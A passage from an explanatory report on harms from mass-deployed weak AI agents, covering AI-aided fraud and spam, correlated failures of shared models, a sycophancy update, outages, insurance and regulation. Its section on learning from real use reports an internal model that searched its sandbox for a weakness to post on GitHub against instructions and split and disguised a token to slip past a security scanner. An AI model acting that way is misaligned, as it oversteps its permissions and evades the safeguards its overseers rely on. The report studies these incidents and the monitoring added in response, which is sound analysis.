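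Japan has seen a sharper increase. Companies there reported 830 data breaches to the privacy regulator in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). They reported 1,256 in the entire previous fiscal year. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that people suspect AI tools were involved in many of the breaches, but it gives no count.

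The number of reports can also rise much faster than the number of attacks, because one attack on a shared online service produces breaches at all the companies that use it. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on 13 November that affected about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would add more reports than the 2,094 the regulator received from April to mid-October. Japan's figures show a serious data security problem, but not how much of it AI caused. The stolen data may still make fraud easier, since a scammer who knows where somebody shops can write a more convincing message.

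### Spam and the people who sort it

Unlike fraud, which needs victims, spam does harm even when nobody believes it, because somebody has to read it before throwing it away. The recipient loses that time, not the sender, so it doesn't affect whether sending the message is profitable.

In April 2025, the security company SentinelOne described AkiraBot, a program that posted advertisements for dubious search-ranking services through the contact forms and chat boxes of small businesses' websites. It had targeted more than 400,000 sites since September 2024 and had gotten messages through to at least 80,000 of them. AkiraBot gave text from each site to GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, which wrote a message that mentioned the business. Filters that look for repeated text would have had trouble recognizing these messages. OpenAI disabled the spammers' access after SentinelOne reported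 the bot.

AkiraBot's messages probably cost little to write. At launch, GPT-4o mini cost 15 cents per million tokens (pieces of words) read and 60 cents per million written. If AkiraBot gave the model 1,000 tokens from each site and got back a 150-token message, 400,000 messages cost about $96. If the owners of the 80,000 sites each spent 30 seconds reading and deleting their message, they lost about 670 hours in total.

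AkiraBot still doesn't prove that the model increased the amount of spam. The program also got around CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots) and hid where its traffic came from, and neither depended on the model's writing. Nobody compared the model's messages with ones made from a fixed template.

Curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, had a related problem with bug reports. From 2019, the project paid rewards to people who found security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended the rewards in January 2026 after a flood of bad reports, many of them AI-written descriptions of flaws that did not exist. He said that the share of genuine reports had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

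Stenberg had said in July 2025 that each report took three or four members of the security team between half an hour and three hours each. At three hours of work per report, the team would once have spent up to 20 hours for each real flaw reported, but it would spend more than 60 hours when fewer than one report in 20 is genuine. For the sender, a report with a 1% chance of earning $500 is worth $5 on average and may take only a few minutes to write with a chatbot. Stenberg ended the rewards, so senders no longer earn anything from these reports.

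AI probably wasn't the only cause. In the same July post, Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI-written junk. Removing those would have raised the share of genuine reports only from 5% to a little over 6%. Either many other reports relied on AI in ways he couldn't see, or people were also writing more bad reports themselves. He said the decision was meant to discourage poor reports whether or not AI had written them.

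The curl case is unusual because a more capable model might have done less harm. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find dozens of real bugs in curl, which the project fixed. A weaker model can write an equally professional-looking report about a bug that doesn't exist, and an expert has to spend an hour finding out that the bug isn't real.

### What else limits fraud

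Writing is only one step in a fraud, and some criminals may have more trouble collecting the money than writing the messages. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) explains that scammers commonly move stolen funds through mule accounts, which belong to people they have recruited with fake job offers or romances. Banks can also block payments, as happened when one volunteer in the Reuters test had recently given his card details to a real scammer, who tried to charge $200. In the romance-baiting compounds, senior staff still take over to extract the money because the syndicates don't trust a machine with that step.

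Heiding and colleagues left the work of collecting the money out of their calculation and say that their profit estimates are probably too high. On their other assumptions, it takes about 79 emails to get one payment of $136. Those emails cost $11 with AI, or about $216 if an expert writes each one by hand. After paying for the AI emails, the criminal has $125 left. At $5.47 an hour, collecting the payment would have to take almost 23 hours to use that up. But a gang with only ten mule accounts can't handle a hundred times as many victims, however cheaply it finds them. It might use AI to find richer victims instead.

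If one company withheld its weak models, criminals could use another's. The NCSC predicted that most groups of attackers would use or adapt commercial and open-source models in the period to 2027. Yet the scam compounds mostly used ChatGPT, even though workers had to disguise their location to reach it. Managers forbade Chinese models because they feared government surveillance. AkiraBot's operators also paid for an OpenAI model when free ones existed. Criminals evidently found the commercial products better or more convenient, so withholding them would have hindered criminals, but nobody has measured how much. A company can at least ban scammers from its own service, whereas it can't cut off someone who has downloaded an open model.

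Most of these criminals also didn't need an agent. The workers in the compounds copied text into a chatbot and pasted its answer into a chat with the victim. The harm came from models that could only write, so delaying agents would not have prevented it, and the evidence gives only limited support for a delay. Agents may matter more when they take over the copying and pasting, since that labor still limits the number of victims.

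Defenders can use cheap models as well. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 381 emails, and it flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. If only 2.75% of the AI emails arrived, the expected takings per email in their calculation would fall from $1.72 to about 5 cents, below the cost of 14 cents. But by the rule of three, a filter that makes no mistakes on 18 legitimate emails could still block up to one in six, which most people wouldn't accept. The model also caught only 81% of everyday phishing emails, and criminals can test their messages against the same model before sending them.

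OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. Banks share data to train their own fraud detection, and researchers are building agents that pose as victims to learn how scammers operate. In computer security, though, an NCSC official argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin, 2026).

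Long scams are particularly hard to filter. Gressel and colleagues ran their romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The filters flagged none of the conversations, probably because the messages looked like ordinary friendly chat.

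## What happens when one model runs inside many products?

The three safety filters came from different companies, yet all of them missed every romance-baiting conversation. Products that run on a single model are even more likely to fail together. When many systems fail at once because of a shared cause, such as the same model or the same update, it is called correlated failure.

### How products come to share a model

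Training a leading language model costs far more than most firms can afford, so they rent one. A travel company that wants a booking agent writes instructions for the model, connects it to the reservation system, and designs the screen its customers see. When a customer asks for something, the company's software sends the request to the model's provider through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The provider runs the model on its own servers and sends back the next step. A bank and a shoe shop may rent the same model, but their customers see unrelated products with different names.

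Firms that rent the same model share its errors, because a model that misreads a date for the bank will probably misread it for the shoe shop too. They can also share its updates and its downtime, depending on how they use it:

| How a firm uses the model | Shared errors | Shared updates | Shared downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents the provider's latest version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rents a fixed version | Yes | Only when the firm changes version | Yes |
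| Downloads an open model and runs it itself | Yes | No | No |

A firm may not know which models it shares with other firms, because its software suppliers also rent models. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that buying from several suppliers doesn't spread the risk if they all build on the same foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. If that model mistook a threat to sue for a filed lawsuit, several insurers could make the same error in their calculations.

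### The same average, with worse days

Suppose that *N* products run on a model and each has a probability *p* of failing on a given day. As with the expected-harm formula, the average number of failures, *Np*, is the same whether or not the products tend to fail together. But correlation changes how much the number varies from day to day:

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Here *r* is the correlation between any two products. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Each product adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance by itself, and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs adds *rp*(1 − *p*). A large group has far more pairs than products, so even a small *r* has a big effect. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day is from the average. With *p* at 1%:

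| Products | Expected failures | Standard deviation if *r* = 0 | Standard deviation if *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 223 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 22,250 |

Many firms can fail on the same day even when the correlation between their failures is only 0.05. For example, 10,000 firms would have that correlation if they shared a model with a fault that appeared on one day in 100, and about 78 firms failed on each ordinary day and about 2,300 on the bad one. The average would still be 100 failures a day, and someone who watched for a month would have a 74% chance of seeing only ordinary days.

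Adding more products doesn't solve this. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the share of products that fail drops from 1 percentage point to 0.01 as the group grows from 100 to a million. At a correlation of 0.05, it only drops from 2.4 to 2.2. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) derives a similar limit for agents that share a model. Adding agents can't reduce their expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, below a certain level. The monograph also models cascades, in which one agent's action sets off others. For example, one agent's sale might lower a share price and prompt other agents to sell. If each failure causes more than one further failure on average, the cascade keeps growing.

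Correlation leaves the expected harm unchanged if each failure does the same harm however many others happen that day. Often, though, a failure does more harm when many happen together. When one airline's booking agent fails, customers can book with another airline, but they can't if most airlines' agents fail together. A support team that can reverse 78 wrong payments before the money leaves may not be able to reverse 2,300 in time.

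### What a shared algorithm does to hiring

Most research on this subject is about hiring. Researchers call many decision-makers' reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an unusual event like a disease that kills the whole crop.

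In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires later gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own list might have had somebody else at the top. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that when two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is better on average than the second name. A firm that adopts the algorithm therefore gains accuracy but loses the benefit of an independent list. It also makes hiring harder for its competitor, because a firm with a more accurate list is more likely to take the best person first.

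Each firm ignores the harm its choice does to the other. So, by the theorem, for any level of staff accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The algorithm's advantage has to be fairly small for this to happen, since a nearly perfect algorithm would help both firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much welfare a related kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there. The theorem also depends on competition. Two households whose agents pay electricity bills don't compete, so they lose nothing in this way, but they might if both agents were trying to book the last seat on a cheap flight.

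A shared algorithm can also treat the same person badly everywhere it is used. Someone wrongly rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but that won't help if the next employer's software makes the same mistake. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by comparing the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected by chance. If three systems each fail 10% of people, all three would fail 0.1% of people by chance, so a real figure of 0.5% would be five times the expected rate.

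Researchers trained groups of small models on German credit records and US census data. Models trained on identical records generally failed more of the same people than models trained on separate samples. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate, so a company that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

The results for shared foundation models were mixed. In tests on photographs of celebrities, failures overlapped more among models trained from scratch than among models built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the one collection of photographs they all learned from. In tests on text, failures overlapped most when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small component on top. Firms that rent a model usually leave it unchanged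 too, so the text result is probably the better guide to agents. However, the models in the text tests only sorted text into categories, and they were far smaller than today's models.

### Does a second supplier help?

Firms can reduce their reliance on a shared model by choosing different suppliers, but different companies' models still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often.

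More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. This slightly favors weak agents, because a group of weak models from different companies should have more varied faults than a group of strong ones. That advantage doesn't apply when all the products run on one model.

Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong answer is often much more tempting than the others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on which baseline, models and questions researchers choose.

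Kim and colleagues also simulated how this agreement would affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants whom its model ranked highest for the same job. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms chose models at random from several companies, about 20% got none. If the firms had picked applicants independently at random, 0.3% would have got none. Using models from several companies therefore removed most of the effect of sharing one, though far from all of it. Some of the remaining 20% may have been poor candidates.

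The same simulations also showed a benefit of sharing a model. When each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs got into firms they liked better if all the firms used one model. The best-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose.

Agents write a lot of software, and programmers have long tried to make software more reliable by writing several versions and taking a majority vote of their outputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. If the programs had failed independently, it would have risen to roughly 0.95. The vote achieved 44% of the possible gain, or less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.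 In a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that people had written separately also failed on many of the same inputs.

A firm might do better by measuring how much models differ before choosing them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured this difference by compressing pairs of answers together, as in a zip file. Two answers with similar patterns take up less space together than two with different patterns. They used this measure to pick diverse groups of five from 38 models. By majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability.

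This modest gain comes from questions with fixed answers, not from agents at work. Tieman and Markou also cite a 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved. Few of the agents refused, so adding another copy of the same model as a supervisor would probably have achieved little.

*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic recommended different brands but left out many of the same lesser-known ones. A customer who switches shopping agents may therefore see some new suggestions, but a small shoemaker that one agent leaves out may be left out by the other too.

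### Five days of flattery

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter people. The model also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to release the update, and finished the next day.
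- **Sunday 27 April:** The problem had become clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI therefore had a partial fix about three days after the release began and a full one after about five.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to train the model, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

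Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

Developers usually try an update on a few users first to stop a shared fault from reaching everyone. That failed here because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and people like flattery. This is the weakness in Christiano's definition of low stakes, which assumes that whoever retrains a system can tell good outputs from bad ones. A larger trial with the same measure might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

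The update affected ChatGPT itself, so it doesn't show what would happen to other firms' products. OpenAI didn't estimate how much harm the update did. But a model doesn't need much skill to flatter people or encourage an impulsive decision, so a weak model could have had the same fault.

### When the provider goes down

Shared downtime is much easier to notice. On 25 July 2026, a configuration update at OpenAI disrupted an internal service that handled logins and other essential functions. OpenAI (2026) reported that some users of ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its API got errors for about 51 minutes, then again for about 34. Other firms' products that use OpenAI's models through the API were also at risk.

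An outage can be worse for people using an agent than for those using a chatbot. The Next Web (2026) noted that people lose a conversation when a chatbot stops, whereas an agent that stops halfway can disrupt all the work it was managing. If an agent stops after cancelling a hotel booking but before making the new one, its user may have nowhere to sleep. OpenAI's agent products had passed 10 million weekly users the week before.

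In another outage, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all had problems within an hour. The programming tool Cursor went down because Claude and Grok did. A firm that had contracts with all three would have had little to fall back on. The timing suggests that the providers depended on some of the same infrastructure, although people switching between services could also have overloaded them.

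Outages seem to be getting more common. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* counts days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of reports on Downdetector, a website where people report faults. Four major AI apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The increase partly reflects growth, because a service with more users gets more reports when it fails. Claude had received almost no reports in early 2025.

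Outages are still among the safest shared failures. An offline agent can't pay the wrong person, people notice at once, and the provider usually restores service within hours. The argument for early release would be strong if all shared failures were like this.

### What insurers and regulators think

Insurers can cover large risks cheaply as long as the losses don't all happen together. Suppose an insurer promises to pay each of 10,000 firms $1 million if the firm's agent fails during the year, and 1% of agents fail in an average year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million. If failures are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $130 million. But if all the agents run on the same model, and one year in a century that model causes about 2,300 of them to fail, the insurer will need $2.3 billion that year.

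Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers could bear a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that causes thousands of losses at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that publicly offered to cover such losses across many policyholders. The paper relied on insurers' public materials, and actual policy wording could differ.

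Leung and colleagues explain that private insurance normally needs independent losses, a limit on total losses and a premium that customers will pay. A failure of a widely used model meets none of these conditions. By contrast, they write, several insurers already offer to cover a chatbot's false statements, because one customer's loss is often unrelated to another's.

Some insurers are ending their coverage of AI risks. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion. Leung and colleagues expect insurers will next limit their total payouts after a failure at one AI provider, or exclude such failures entirely.

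Many people who warn about these risks also make money from insuring against them. Aon arranges insurance, and specialist firms such as Armilla and AIUC sell policies for AI failures. But Kalinich's remark was more than a sales pitch, because he was describing a loss that insurers are reluctant to cover.

Insurance coverage is also a poor guide to which AI failures occur. Seven products cover model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents that found none involving it. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

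None of this work documents a mass loss from a fault in a shared agent. Leung and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no AI event affecting many policyholders "has yet forced a public-private solution". They were comparing AI with terrorism, for which the US government shares insurers' largest losses. A smaller shared loss could have escaped notice, especially if each firm treated it as its own mistake, but the argument that a very large one could happen is still theoretical.

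*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few AI providers as one way AI could threaten the whole financial system. A parliamentary committee also heard evidence that British firms rely on too few providers. A bank can check its own supplier but can't see how many other banks use the same one, so only an authority that collects this information from all of them can measure the shared risk.

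Britain is bringing some technology providers partly under financial regulation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that the rules mainly give designated providers governance duties similar to those of the firms they serve. These duties might catch a careless update before release, but they are less suited to cascades. According to the same paper, existing tools for system-wide risk focus on human failures, not on agents reacting to one another.

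### One model to repair

An important advantage of a shared model is that its provider can find a fault once and repair it for everyone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes a similar point about hiring. If one algorithm ranks all the candidates, investigators can trace discrimination directly to it, whereas with many algorithms the outcome depends on how they interact. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem about the harm a shared algorithm can do.

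They offer another defense of monoculture that doesn't apply to most agents. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed whether or not firms share an algorithm, because whenever one applicant loses a job, another gets it. But when an agent deletes somebody's files, nobody else benefits.

The argument about repair does apply to agents, and the benefit can be large. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million tasks, a company notices it after ten cases, and engineers then take two days to fix it. If one model handles 30 million tasks a day, the company notices within eight hours, and the fault causes 60 more failures during the repair, for a total of 70. Now suppose ten models from different companies each handle 3 million tasks a day, and each has its own equally rare fault. Each company takes more than three days to notice and has 16 failures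 by the time the fault is fixed. The total is 160, more than twice as many as with the shared model.

For rare faults that cause separate, modest losses, this advantage probably outweighs the shared exposure. It matters less when a fault is common enough for any company to notice quickly, and it can't make up for losses that are much worse when they happen together. If an update makes the shared model fail in one task in 100, and the company needs two hours to withdraw it, the model will have failed 25,000 times by then. If the ten companies each made the same mistake on a different day, they would also cause 25,000 failures in total, but banks and support teams would handle only 2,500 at a time.

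Releasing each update gradually can give a provider most of the benefit of sharing with less of the risk. If only 1% of users had received the bad update, the model would have failed 250 times before the company withdrew it. Gradual release works for faults that show up in what the company measures, such as failed payments, but it didn't work for flattery. Companies also have to make repairs as carefully as other changes, because a faulty repair also reaches every user. OpenAI's July outage began with a routine configuration update.

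The provider also has to learn about the fault. It can see the requests that a firm's agent sends to the model, but usually not whether a parcel later went to the wrong house. The firm hears from the customer but may not know that other firms have had the same complaint. If each firm refunds its own customers without reporting the fault, it can last for months even though thousands of people have noticed it.

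After a provider repairs a fault, firms that rent a fixed version of the model don't get the repair until they change versions. Open models are even harder to repair. Thousands of firms can download the same model with all its errors, and a fault that one firm finds will stay in the other copies until each firm replaces its own.

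## Do these harms undercut the case for releasing agents early?

Weak agents do harm, and the people who favor releasing them early have not claimed otherwise. They can still defend their argument by saying that it was only about catastrophes, that companies can repair smaller harms, that some faults appear only in real use, and that waiting has drawbacks too.

### Did "stakes" always mean catastrophe?

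A defender of early release can say that buying the wrong shoes is a nuisance, and that nobody who wrote about low "stakes" had nuisances in mind. This fits how AI companies decide which models need extra protection. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds for catastrophic risk, or if Anthropic had added stronger safeguards and checked that they were enough. Neither condition mentioned how many people would use the model.

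OpenAI also reserves its *Preparedness Framework* for "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A shopping error isn't severe or new, and the shop can usually reverse it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms.

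Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on frameworks like these, as the policy research organization GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California's law, SB 53, sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI's framework. The law's text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in "a single incident".

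The words "single incident" exclude the combined harm of many small errors. At $900,000 a day, the imaginary agent would do $1 billion of harm in just over three years, but its largest single error would cost $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold. Fraud can also stay below the threshold, since the $893 million of AI-related losses in the FBI's figures came from thousands of separate complaints.

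One bad update could make millions of agents overpay within an hour, and a court might treat that as one incident, since the law doesn't define "incident". But to qualify, the model would still have to do one of three things: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's or user's control, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime. These crimes include theft by false pretense, so an AI that ran scams by itself could qualify. An agent that paid the wrong person because it misread an account number probably wouldn't, because an accidental payment isn't theft.

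SB 53 also applies only to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less is outside the law even if it has a hundred million users. The legislature partly anticipated this problem, finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that California may then need more legislation.

Anthropic no longer looks only at capability. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 has a table of "capability or usage" thresholds. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, even if they have only "moderate capacity" for acting autonomously and deceptively. Anthropic worries that such a system could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It expects the threshold to apply mainly to models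 working inside AI companies for now, and perhaps later to models in government. A shopping agent is far from that threshold, but Anthropic has accepted that access and reliance can make a moderately capable model dangerous.

The EU's AI Act goes further by also taking reach into account. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

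To make that decision, the Commission must consider criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, quotes the two that concern reach. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The law presumes that it does once the model is available to "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union". The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the law sets no threshold.

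Reaching 10,000 business users doesn't automatically put a model in the group, because it settles only one of the criteria and the European Commission still has to decide. The Act is also unclear about whether reach can be enough. The definition on the Commission's *Article 3* page ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a weak model could never pose a systemic risk, however many users it had. But the Commission's *Recital 111* page, which explains the purpose of the rules, says a model presents systemic risk if it has such capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The Commission has since written that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach.

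Röttger and colleagues fall between the two sides. They argue that a model with wide reach can do harm without being highly capable, and that this is almost certainly happening already, but that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes. Their main concern is a biased chatbot that slightly shifts the opinions of millions of people, so they don't consider agents that spend money. They also propose to measure reach by counting users, which would miss non-users like the man who came to buy Robb's keyboard.

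Defenders are therefore right that most of the harms in this report are not catastrophes as companies and lawmakers define them. But this defense replaces the claim that a weak model's mistakes are cheap with the narrower claim that they are not catastrophic. An agent can cost people hundreds of millions of dollars a year without doing anything catastrophic, so a company that relies on the narrower claim still has to show that the benefits of a mass release are worth that cost.

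### Which harms can companies repair?

Companies can often put things right afterwards with a refund, a restored backup or a corrected model. How much this helps depends on the harm:

| Harm | Best available repair | What the victim still loses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item bought by card | Return or refund | Time, and sometimes postage |
| Deleted files | Restoring a backup | Work since the last backup, or everything if there is none |
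| Instant or cryptocurrency payment to the wrong person | Asking for the money back | Often the whole sum |
| Disclosed address or tax return | None | Privacy, and perhaps safety |
| Bad advice that the user followed | Correcting the advice | Whatever the decision cost |
| A stranger's wasted time | An apology | The time |

Refunds work very well for everyday shopping errors. Suppose the imaginary agent's users get refunds for all 3,000 of its daily $50 errors, and each refund takes 20 minutes. If their time is worth $12 an hour, each user loses $4 instead of $50, and the daily cost of these errors falls from $150,000 to $12,000. But if nobody can reverse the larger errors, the agent's total harm only falls from $900,000 a day to $762,000. Refunds therefore remove 92% of the losses from the most common errors but only 15% of the total. These percentages depend on invented numbers, but people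 do find it easier to recover a small payment to a shop than a large one to a stranger, such as a house deposit.

A refund may also shift a loss to someone else. If the shoes come back worn, the shop or the agent's provider loses the money the user gets back. This can still be a good arrangement, because a provider that pays for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them.

Information is the hardest thing to take back. In a 2026 test, OpenAI had an internal model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to find faster ways to train a small language model. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it also posted them on GitHub, where the contest's rules said to send entries. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of those six came from Claude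 Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same contest.

This leak helped the other contestants and probably did OpenAI little harm. If the model had posted a customer's medical records, closing the entry would have been just as ineffective.

A patch to a shared model can prevent the next error in every product that uses it, but it doesn't restore money or data people have already lost, as refunds and backups can.

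### What can a company learn from real use?

OpenAI's account of its internal model is the best case for learning about agents by using them, because the company describes what went wrong and what it changed. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some staff use it, watched what it did, and found behavior that existing tests had missed.

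The main new problem was persistence. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier in their sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach), but the new model often kept trying. In the speedrun test, it spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and used it to reach GitHub, where earlier models had given up on posting.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that held them. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner did not detect it. It told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner. Each step could look harmless to a safeguard that checked one action at a time.

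OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

1. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
3. It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.
4. It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed case was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating partly reflects luck. OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account.

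This is good evidence for a small, closely watched release. OpenAI credits its success to limited, monitored use, and both conditions are hard to keep with millions of customers. A company can read its own employees' sessions in detail, but customers would reasonably object to the same treatment. The company can also pause an internal tool with little disruption, whereas pausing a popular agent would interrupt bookings, refunds and other companies' products.

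The account is also a problem for the idea that weak agents teach companies how to handle strong ones. Companies could have used the earlier models at scale for years without discovering this persistence, because those models gave up. Companies can learn other things from weak agents, such as how scammers write hostile web pages, which confirmation screens people read, and how shops handle disputes. These lessons are mostly about people and websites, so they should carry over to new models better than lessons about a model's own habits.

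Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a related criticism in 2025. He argued that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems very often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI could always do this because some of its new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The long-running model was one such system. OpenAI handled it well because it gave the model to a few employees first, not because customers had already used something similar.

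OpenAI had also been cautious earlier, in 2019, when it held back GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. It gave some journalists a limited demonstration, then released a partial version, and released the full model months later. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the discussions about GPT-2, disputes OpenAI's claim, in its 2025 post on safety, that it was cautious because it expected sudden jumps. In comments that Nolan quotes, he said that this expectation had nothing to do with it, and that OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned each time.

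If Brundage is right, GPT-2 was an early example of iterative deployment, with a model far weaker than today's agents. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he thought OpenAI's post implied that the company should "just keep shipping" unless people who want caution have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That rule would work especially badly for rare failures, since evidence of them only appears after many people have used the product.

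Rare failures are also where a few employees can't replace a larger group of users. Suppose an agent makes a particular serious error once in a million tasks. The company recognizes the error as soon as it happens, and engineers take two days to correct it:

| Who uses the agent | Tasks a day | Time for a 95% chance of seeing the error | Expected errors during the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 testers | 1,000 | About 8 years | 0.002 |
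| 100,000 early users | 100,000 | 30 days | 0.2 |
| 10 million users | 30 million | 2.4 hours | 60 |

A thousand testers would probably never find the error, so defenders are right that companies need wider use. But a hundred thousand users would probably reveal it within a month, so the company doesn't need 10 million. The company could then correct the error before it happened again. OpenAI did something like this when it spent two months refining Dots with its keenest subscribers before offering them more widely.

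### What does waiting cost?

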